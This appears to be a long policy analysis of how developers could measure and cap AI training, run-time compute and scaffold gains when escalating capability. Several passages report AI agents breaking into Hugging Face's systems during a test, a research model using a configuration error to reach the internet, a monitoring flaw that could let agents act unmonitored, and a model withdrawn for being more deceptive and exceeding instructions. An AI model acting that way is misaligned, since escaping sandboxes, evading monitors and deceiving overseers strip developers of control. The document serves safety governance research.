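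Including the teacher's compute prevents the recorded dose from falling when a small model inherits a large one's abilities, but it makes increases in the student's own compute hard to see. If the developer in this example trained a second student with twice the compute, the full count would rise by only 9%. A company could use the full count to decide whether a model is among its most powerful, and the student's own count to decide how far it has moved along the scale since the last test.

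### OpenAI holds back a run

In August 2026, OpenAI became the first developer in this history to publicly hold back a reinforcement learning run because of its size and the risk. The previous month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned frontier run stayed on hold while it did smaller-scale training to study the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence that the models behave as intended.

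According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, so run size was not the only consideration.

OpenAI said it considers frontier reinforcement learning one of its riskiest activities because a capable model gets tools and may be able to reach sensitive systems or the internet. A pretraining run produces a model that nobody has used yet, whereas in reinforcement learning the model acts thousands of times before the run ends. Some of the exposure therefore begins during training, which is important for the comparison with drug trials. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training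 after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after teams of AI agents had tried to break out of the restricted environments and OpenAI had fixed the flaws they found.

Three days before training resumed, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it treats a full safety case as a goal to work towards.

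The guidelines resemble a trial protocol in several ways. According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another staff member writes a dissent looking for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The developer should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* gives generating data and grading as its own examples of such uses. Nobody could tell from a count of operations that a successor had learned from a deceptive model's output.

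By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review at each stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Reinforcement learning therefore needs permission, at least at one company, but these requirements are not yet an escalation rule. They resemble a drug trial protocol with a review committee and stopping rules but no dose schedule, because OpenAI has published neither the size of the run it held back nor a maximum ratio between one run and the next. It bases how closely it monitors a run on the model's capability and access to tools. In August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.

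The record of harms is also incomplete. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

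### A proposed limit on pretraining

OpenAI's most explicit proposal for a common scale leaves out reinforcement learning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss in the scaling law. Pachocki thinks that pretraining creates a model's abilities, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly draw them out.

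Pachocki published OpenAI's figures from a held-out sample of the company's code. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model began solving open mathematics problems at about 0.76, and OpenAI expects further major abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within them until they can monitor and understand AI behaviour better.

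Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05 gives a rough conversion from loss to effective compute. Lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 corresponds to about 37x more effective compute, and going from 0.76 to the expected range corresponds to another 5x to 9x. But the exponent comes from much smaller models trained on other text, and nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on this code. If that minimum were 0.4 and the exponent applied to the loss above it, going from 0.76 to the near edge of the range would take 38x more effective compute instead of 5x.

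Pachocki's measure accounts for improvements in pretraining data and methods, which a raw compute count leaves out. He acknowledges that companies use different test data, that perplexity does not translate directly into performance on particular tasks, and that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. GPT-5 exposed this last weakness. Other developers would also need a shared test set, since OpenAI is unlikely to give competitors its private code.

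The stronger objection is that models with the same pretraining compute may differ in harm. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more inclined to exceed its instructions. The company hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning for future GPT-6 models, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. If that works, OpenAI will consider one model fit to release and another unfit, though both have the same perplexity and pretraining compute. A plot of harm against pretraining compute would put both at the same dose.

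A developer could instead record reinforcement learning as a second dose and apply its maximum ratio to that dose alone, not to the total. The exchange rate is unknown, so the cautious assumption is one for one. A developer that allows itself 2x steps would then test after every doubling of reinforcement learning compute, even while that compute is only 1% of the total. It would start each run from the same base model. While the runs are this small, it could also repeat each level with several random seeds, which is too expensive to do with frontier pretraining. Three runs at 1% of the pretraining compute add only 3%, but at Grok 4's proportions they would use as much compute as three more pretraining runs.

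The steps would be comparable only if the mix of tasks stayed the same. A developer that adds a new kind of training task, such as breaking into simulated networks, should treat it like a new drug and start again from a low dose, even if training on it takes little compute.

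## How far compute spent at run time replaces compute spent in training

After a developer has set how much reinforcement learning a model gets, customers decide how long it works on each problem. If run-time compute could replace training compute without limit, the training dose would be a poor guide to the system people actually use. If the gains from run-time compute level off at a known point, a developer could keep using training compute as the measure of dose and add a fixed allowance for those gains.

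### Two ways to spend more on one problem

A user can have a model reason for longer before it answers, or have it make many separate attempts and keep one. Both take about two operations per parameter for each token generated. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a 10,000-token answer takes 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP. A thousand such answers take 1.4 × 10^18, which is less than a millionth of the pretraining compute. Making a thousand attempts per question is expensive for a company that answers millions of requests a day, but not for someone with a single important problem.

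Separate attempts help only if someone can tell which of them succeeded. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of including a right answer, which a perfect checker will find. But if the checker accepts every right answer and also 5% of the wrong ones, only about 17% of the answers it accepts are right, so the user's chance of getting a right answer never rises above that, however many attempts the model makes. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar result in a simplified mathematical model. Extra attempts beat extra training when the checker is good and the task is easy enough, and their advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

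Researchers show the trade-off between training compute and run-time compute with curves of equal capability. They plot one against the other and join all the combinations that give the same score. In the middle of such a curve, a developer can use less of one kind by using more of the other. At the ends, the curve runs nearly parallel to the axes, forming an L shape, because beyond some point more of one kind no longer makes up for a shortage of the other.

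### An estimate from before reasoning models

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) plots the combinations of training and run-time compute that give equal capability in several older systems, including programs that play the board game Hex. A Hex program can use more compute at run time by searching more positions before each move. For weak programs, about 40 times more search cut the training compute needed by a factor of ten. More training could not bring a program near perfect play without more search.

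They expected the exchange rate to depend on the task.

| Kind of task | Increase in run-time compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10x to 100x | About 10x |
| Reasoning in steps, or tasks that split into easier parts | 100x to 1,000x | About 100x |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 100,000x to 1,000,000x | 1,000x to 10,000x |

The last row comes mostly from DeepMind's AlphaCode, which wrote many candidate programs for each coding problem. Villalobos and Atkinson had low confidence in this row because they extrapolated over twice the range of their data. On an easier set of mathematics problems, extra attempts eventually stopped helping, even when a single right answer among the attempts counted as success.

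These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. They were made before reasoning models existed, and the two researchers did not quantify the gains from step-by-step reasoning because they found too little data. Villalobos and Matteo Pistillo later used the estimates in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, which gives the second row as the usual case and the third as the range for mathematics and coding. In 2023, the two researchers had expected a smaller saving of about 10x on most language tasks.

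### What public test results show

Ruiloba Portilla looked for the same trade-off in reasoning models. He combined test scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. His main analysis used four tests: GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), the AIME mathematics competition, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents. He sorted the results into eight bands by tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band.

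Scores rose with tokens and then levelled off for models from every half-year he examined. When he grouped the models by training compute, those with more of it scored higher at every token budget. He concluded that the best performance still takes both training and run-time compute. This fits Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns*, according to which the trade-off is often useful over only a few orders of magnitude.

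His main estimate is that using one order of magnitude less training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more compute at run time. It comes from GPQA Diamond, where models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% and models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. But the ratio of those token counts is 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, while 1.4 orders of magnitude would be a factor of 25. Rounding can't explain the difference.

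Both numbers are within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson gave, so the correction doesn't overturn his conclusion, but it does matter for a dose. Using 100 times more tokens is worth 27 times more training compute at 1.4 and 53 times more at 1.16, a difference as large as a 2x escalation step.

A larger model also uses more operations for each token, so the ratio of tokens overstates the ratio of FLOP. If a developer increases model size and training text in proportion, ten times more training compute means about 3.2 times more parameters. The smaller model's 14.4 times more tokens would then take only about 4.5 times more FLOP, or 0.66 orders of magnitude. Many recent models are smaller than that rule implies, so the real correction is probably smaller. With the ratio of active parameters in the pair of OpenAI models below, the figure would be about 10 times more FLOP, or 1.0 orders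 of magnitude. On this test, each order of magnitude of run-time compute replaced about one order of magnitude of training compute or more, which is at or above the top of the range cited in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*.

The averages also mix models of different ages, which is a harder problem. The ten best results in a high-token band probably come mostly from recent reasoning models, while a low-token band also includes older models that barely reason. Part of the rise along the curve may therefore come from better training rather than more tokens. The comparison between levels of training compute has the same weakness, because Ruiloba Portilla did not split those groups by release date.

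### Two models released on the same day

Comparing gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b avoids the problem of differing release dates, because OpenAI published both on the same day. The larger model used about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP in training, nine times the smaller model's 5.5 × 10^23. MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow the smaller model and ban the larger. Ruiloba Portilla compared the two models' scores at low and high reasoning effort.

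The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller model from each tenfold increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer service with tools, the smaller model gained more from each increase. The larger model's advantage from extra tokens was generally greater on harder tests, though ranking the tests by this advantage did not exactly match Epoch AI's difficulty ranking.

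These ratios come from two data points per model, and a ratio of slopes can be large simply because the smaller slope is close to zero. If one model gains one point and the other gains five, the ratio is 5 although neither has improved much. Still, on a task where the larger model gains more from each extra token, more reasoning widens the gap, and the smaller model may never catch up. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that run-time compute replaces training compute best on harder tasks, but these results suggest the opposite.

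Caparelli Piochi argues that training compute no longer reliably predicts what a deployed model can do. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, which he puts at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP and which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. But both models reason at length, and OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, so the match may have come from a better training method. He also cites a finding that small models with extended reasoning can beat models 14 times larger at standard settings. This shows what a user can get out of a small model, but the larger model might regain its lead if it also had more time to reason.

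### A fixed allowance

Suppose that run-time gains do level off, and call the most they can be worth M, as a multiple of training compute. The full dose is then C × M. If M is the same for every model, it cancels when a developer compares a new model with the last one:

$$\frac{C_{\text{new}} \times M}{C_{\text{old}} \times M} = \frac{C_{\text{new}}}{C_{\text{old}}}$$

Allowing for run-time compute doesn't change the size of a 4x step in training compute. It matters only when setting a maximum dose. Suppose extra run-time compute could make a model perform like one trained with 100 times as much compute (M = 100). If MIRI wanted no system to exceed what a 10^24 FLOP model can do without that extra compute, it would have to lower its proposed ban to 10^22 FLOP, the level at which its proposal now only begins monitoring.

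In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting the run-time compute a developer actually uses instead of a fixed maximum. They suppose that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 FLOP per request, but the developer uses 10^15. They describe this as three extra orders of magnitude and treat it as equivalent to two orders of magnitude more training compute, which gives a total of 10^26 FLOP. The increase is four orders of magnitude, not three. The error makes no difference for tasks where gains level off after two or three orders of magnitude, but the total would be higher for mathematics or coding. The method also works only if the developer knows how much compute each request uses.

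The fixed allowance works for escalation steps only if M stays constant across models and across users, and there are reasons to doubt both.

### Useful budgets keep rising

Ruiloba Portilla found that the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew over time. If a new model can make good use of ten times as many tokens as the last one, M rises about 7.3x at his corrected exchange rate. A developer that also doubled its training compute would believe it had taken a 2x step, but the full step would be nearly 15x.

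AISI has better evidence, because its researchers gave different models the same software and the same budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, they allowed 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, far more than testers usually do. When a model's context window filled up, the software replaced earlier steps with a summary. The models could also submit new answers repeatedly. The researchers counted a score as still rising if it was growing by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens when the budget ran out.

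In hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On TerminalBench, which tests work on a computer's command line, all six models tested were still improving at 10 million. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. That test used only 12 problems, so a single problem could noticeably change the result. Newer models did better mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably, and they did not consistently need fewer tokens.

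Gains can also level off with longer reasoning but not with separate attempts. The table shows the average gains from raising the usual budget to the tested one and from splitting the tested budget into ten shorter attempts.

| Benchmark | Usual and tested budget (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from splitting it into ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points | 2.8 points |
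| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points | 18.9 points |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points | 6.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points | 2.8 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points | 28.3 points |

On HealthBench, extra compute looked useless when it only lengthened the reasoning, but splitting the same budget across ten attempts raised the share of passing answers from 50% to 78%. However, the last column counts a success if any of the ten attempts was good, and a patient has no automatic way to find the good one. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that gains depend on the task and on how the system searches and checks its answers. Splitting also helped newer models less, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

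These results show that a tester can't find M from where the previous generation levelled off. The gains may not continue forever, though, and a curve that is still rising at 50 million tokens may flatten at 100 million.

### Who is spending, and on what

The allowance for run-time compute must also account for whoever will spend the most on a single target, possibly a government rather than an ordinary customer. Villalobos and Atkinson predicted in 2023 that companies would sell versions of their models that are cheap to run, while only a few users would have access to stronger versions that use more compute.

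Work that needs a large run-time budget is also getting cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis index falls by a median of 73x a year. If that held for other tasks, work that costs $30,000 today would cost about $400 a year from now. The estimate is very uncertain, and it reflects better models as well as lower prices. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6x.

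Villalobos and Atkinson thought hacking might be one of the tasks where attempts are easy to check, and on which run-time compute therefore replaces the most training. An attacker can copy a program to a private machine, let a model try thousands of ways to break it, and see at once whether any worked. Failed attempts use up only compute, because the target never notices them. An allowance for run-time compute based on science questions would therefore be too small for hacking, one of the dangers that testers worry about most.

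### The Erdős problems

Formal mathematics is close to the ideal case for run-time compute, and Epoch AI has published a model's results there at several levels of spending. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

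A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two of Anthropic's Claude models settled none. Epoch AI then ran Astra again on most of the conjectures, some several times, with larger budgets and different software around the model. Across all attempts, Astra settled five.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
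| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run. The $20,000 figure appears to be 68 attempts at $300 each, and it understates what Epoch AI spent. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the testers' software used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that reached the limit actually cost $545 to $572 each, which puts the run at about $37,000. With the larger budget, Astra also disproved conjecture 1 for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom removed that result from the score because its cost was over the limit.

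Astra settled three conjectures for about $37,000 in actual spending and five for about $220,000, so six times the money produced two more successes. Returns diminished but did not stop, and a tester who kept strictly to $300 would have missed three of the five. Epoch AI also made 172 completed attempts on 56 of the other conjectures, about three each, and none succeeded. Three failures on a conjecture don't show that Astra can't settle it, because with a one-in-three chance per attempt, as it may have had on 548 and 571, it would still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time.

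The test also supports Ruiloba Portilla on one point. The four other models had no success with the same nominal budget as Astra, so $300 of run-time compute did not make up for a weaker model. It is unknown whether $30,000 would have, because Epoch AI reports larger budgets only for Astra.

Other groups have since solved more. By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A stronger model, more run-time compute or both could explain the increase from five to 17. Epoch AI complained in September, in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), that AI companies disclose little about the experiments behind their mathematical results. Outsiders who don't know how much compute was used can't tell how much each cause contributed, so they can't use the increase to estimate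 M.

### Measuring the allowance for each model

A developer can still use an allowance if it measures M separately for each model and each dangerous ability. It could test at the normal budget, then at 10 and 100 times as much, using both one long attempt and many short ones. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the developer should extrapolate to the most that a serious attacker could afford. For example, if a model gains five points for each tenfold increase and the tests stopped at $300 per task, an attacker with $30,000 might get another ten points. This method is crude, but a developer that skips it is assuming that the score stops rising at the largest budget it tested.

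A developer that runs the model on its own machines can also treat the run-time budget as a dose. It could release the model with a limit on the compute a customer can use for one task, watch how people use the model, and raise the limit in steps. Customers could get around the limit by splitting a task between accounts, so the developer would have to look for that.

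## How much tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning add after release

A developer can limit how much compute a customer uses on one task but has little control over the software customers connect to the model. If it publishes the weights, it also can't control how people fine-tune them. A fixed allowance, like the one for run-time compute, could cover these changes only if the total improvement from them had a known maximum.

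### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed measuring such improvements in units of training compute. Suppose a developer trained a model with C operations and wants to know how much a web browser adds to it. It tests the model without the browser and then with it. It then estimates C′, the number of operations it would have needed to train a model that does as well without a browser. The compute-equivalent gain is

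$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Researchers calculate effective compute for an addition to a finished model the same way they do for a better training method.

Davidson and colleagues took scores from published papers rather than running experiments. Those papers rarely included a plain model that scored exactly the same as the enhanced one, so they could often give only a minimum for the gain. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20x. Toolformer could also call a translation program, but it was not significantly better at translation.

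Scores for plain models of two sizes make it possible to estimate how much extra pretraining compute a new method is worth. In one case, researchers found a better way to train the checker that picks the best of many answers to a mathematics problem, which raised the score by 8 points. Using about 200 times more pretraining compute had raised it by 20 points, so the new method was worth about an 8x increase in pretraining compute (200^(8/20)).

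The table gives one example of each of the five types of enhancement. The compute each one needs is shown relative to the compute used in the original training and to the compute normally used to run the model.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Run-time cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20x on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9x on many tests | None | 10x |
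| Scaffolds | An agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10x on a coding test | None | About 80x |
| Choosing a solution | A checker that ranks 100 answers | Over 26x on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200x |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5x on science, over 67x on mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" found that most of the techniques it surveyed improved performance more than a 5x increase in training compute would, and that fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Toolformer's fine-tuning used 0.1%. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, that share would be 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP. The 16 H100 chips that MIRI's proposed agreement would let anyone keep unmonitored could do that much computation in under five days at full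 speed.

These figures should be adjusted down substantially. The largest model in the step-by-step comparison was trained on too little text for its size, which made extra compute look less useful and the prompt more useful. When Davidson and colleagues used data from newer models, the gains were smaller. A high gain can also mean only that more training compute hardly helps on that test. When no plain model can do the task at all, the ratio is meaningless, so they gave no figure for many agents.

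The gains can't simply be multiplied either. Multiplying the minimums in the table gives about 234,000x, but Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish when people combine several enhancements for the same task. The thousandfold gain from specialised data that Goemans and colleagues cite comes from Davidson and colleagues' paper, probably from a fit that gave 1,700x on one mathematics test. Davidson and colleagues thought some results of that fit were implausibly high.

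The survey is now mostly of historical interest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper that counts these gains as a further multiplier on effective compute, notes that nearly all the surveyed enhancements date from 2022 and 2023. Developers have since built several into training, so reasoning models work step by step without a special prompt and learn to use tools before release. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey with current models.

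### Newer measurements

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), which compares optimised scaffolds with larger models from the same family, comes closest to giving a new compute-equivalent gain. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with an optimised scaffold beat the 32-billion-parameter version with the basic one. If both versions were trained on the same amount of text, the scaffold's gain was equivalent to more than 4x the training compute. But the scaffold also made the small model more reliable on easy questions and worse at hard ones, which a safety tester who recorded only the 4x gain would miss.

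Most other studies report percentage points. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports larger gaps on a smaller version of the test. When testers replaced a scaffold made for programming with a general-purpose one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%. These drops show how badly an unsuitable scaffold can mislead a tester, but they are weaker evidence of how much a new scaffold improves on one that already suits the task.

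### One set of weights, two scores

A current model's score can change greatly with its harness, even when its weights stay the same. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests of general reasoning, tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The score compares the number of moves a model makes with the number people need. In results published on 3 September 2026, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

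The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward through a game. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long conversations instead of cutting them off. OpenAI uses both features in its own products.

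ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
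| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The better harness was also cheaper at every level of reasoning effort, so its gain would not have shown up in a count of training operations or in an allowance for extra run-time compute. With the Standard harness, low effort scored half as much as no reasoning, so testers cannot assume that more effort always gives a higher score.

ARC Prize treats only the Standard result as a like-for-like comparison between companies, because every model gets the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter lets a model use features its own maker designed, so part of any difference between two models may come from those features. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, mixed the two by comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness.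 The like-for-like increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI had already shown in July that its two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

The Standard harness arguably lacks something Astra learned to rely on in training, which would make 99.9% closer to its ordinary ability and 62.7% the result of poor elicitation. On that view, nothing was added after release from OpenAI's perspective, but an outsider who judged the model by its Standard score would have underestimated it by 37 percentage points.

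*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that Johan Land, an independent researcher, built for an earlier, non-interactive set of puzzles. Models from more than one company propose up to 29 solutions to each puzzle, some by reasoning in text, some from images and some by writing code. Three judge models then read all the reasoning together and pick two answers, the number the test allows. The system scored 72.9% on ARC Prize's non-public puzzles, at $38.99 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro, the best single model on Land's list, scored 54.2%.

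Some of those 18.7 points come from spending more at run time, but better selection among candidate answers also helped. On the public puzzles, the judges picked seven more correct solutions than a majority vote would have, and they accounted for 13% of the system's cost. No single developer's training record covers this system, because it combines models from several developers.

Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with the company's harness, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and it would be much weaker evidence if the company used the public games, which anyone can study in advance.

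### Whether stronger models gain less

If scaffolds mainly made up for weaknesses in the model, the gains would shrink as models improved, and a developer at the frontier could use a small allowance for them. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern for bug fixing. On SWE-bench Verified, the OpenHands scaffold added 13.6 points to a minimal one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 5.5 points for the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. The gain also fell by more than half on the logistic scale that Ho and colleagues used to compare benchmarks, so the smaller room for improvement at higher scores doesn't explain the drop. In *Beyond the Model*'s own tests on a similar benchmark, the full-featured OpenCode scaffold added about 6 points for the weakest of five Qwen models and 2.7 for the strongest.

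Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, make the best case that the base model is the main constraint. They tested models on machine-learning competitions, with the same hardware and 24 hours each. A single session of a coding agent with a few simple tools matched or beat four elaborate systems with every frontier model they tried. One elaborate system may have been ahead with a smaller model, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Running three agents in parallel and letting them message each other cut the share of competitions in which they won a medal from 55.7% to 33.3%.

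Even so, their minimal agent let the model read files and run code itself. This had by far the largest effect they measured, and frontier models gained a great deal from it. Their results suggest that testers need to provide a good working environment but can skip most of what people build on top of it.

Some scaffold gains also come from using more run-time compute. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) cites a finding that automatically improving a scaffold does not reliably beat making many parallel attempts with the same budget. A developer that adds separate allowances for scaffolds and run-time compute would then count part of the gain twice.

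On longer and more open-ended work, the pattern reverses. Hu and colleagues also tested models on ProgramBench, which requires writing a whole program from scratch. Only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode, which added 8.8 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Davidson and colleagues reported something similar in 2023. Step-by-step prompting helped larger models more, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. Goemans and colleagues expect better models to gain less from basic tools and more from complex scaffolds.

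The two patterns are compatible if a scaffold helps most with tasks at the edge of a model's ability, where the model is strong enough to follow the extra steps but still needs them. On bug fixing, OpenCode did little for the early DeepSeek-R1, helped the middle models most, and improved DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by only 0.6 points, or two bugs out of 300. For a safety test, the growing gains matter more than the shrinking ones, because testers are looking for dangerous tasks that a model is only beginning to manage.

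A technique that helps with one task may hurt with another. Summarising the history helped GPT-5.6 Sol on the puzzle games, where the alternative was to drop old messages. On ProgramBench it lowered Qwen3.7-Max's score by 4.9 points, because the summaries lost details the model needed later, whereas the minimal scaffold had kept the full history. The allowance for scaffolds, like the one for run-time compute, therefore has to be measured separately for each dangerous ability.

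### Headroom for gains nobody has found

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that even testers who use the best enhancements they know of find only a lower bound on what a model can do. Because of this limit, Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer, such as a lower pass mark. In 2023 Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a danger threshold as met if the model passed half of the tasks.

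A 10% pass mark accounts well for some later gains, such as those from repeated attempts. If a model completes a task 10% of the time, a user who makes ten independent attempts and can recognise success has about a 65% chance of succeeding. The pass mark doesn't account for gains on tasks the model never completes in testing, where a new tool or scaffold could make the largest difference.

Few developers have said how much headroom they allow for enhancements made after training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's policy 25% on how it handles these enhancements. The company promised to account for the uncertainty but did not say how large it was.

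There is some evidence that the room for further gains could be small on familiar tasks. Hu and colleagues built a simple scaffold from five common components and ran it on all of ProgramBench. With Qwen3.7-Max it scored 50.3%, compared with 42.9% for the minimal scaffold, 51.7% for OpenCode and 52.3% for Anthropic's Claude Code. Switching from one good scaffold to another seems to add only a point or two.

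A developer could measure this for dangerous abilities too, by testing a model it released a year ago with the best scaffold available at the time and again with the best one available now. The difference would be a rough estimate of how much a year of outside work adds. Repeating this for several old models would show how much the figure varies.

Such an estimate could still be too low, because the people and programs that build scaffolds are also improving. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini did better with a scaffold it wrote for itself, and better still with scaffolds that stronger models wrote for it. A developer can't test a new model with a scaffold from a stronger model that doesn't exist yet. Astra may not need an outside builder, since it wrote its own map readers, planners and search programs for each game when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code.

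Developers also probably cannot remove the problem by training the scaffold's benefits into the model before release. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested this in controlled tasks and with agents. Models of the same size that learned from a scaffolded teacher still performed worse than the teacher, though larger models and longer reasoning could narrow or close the gap.

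### Testing the same model again

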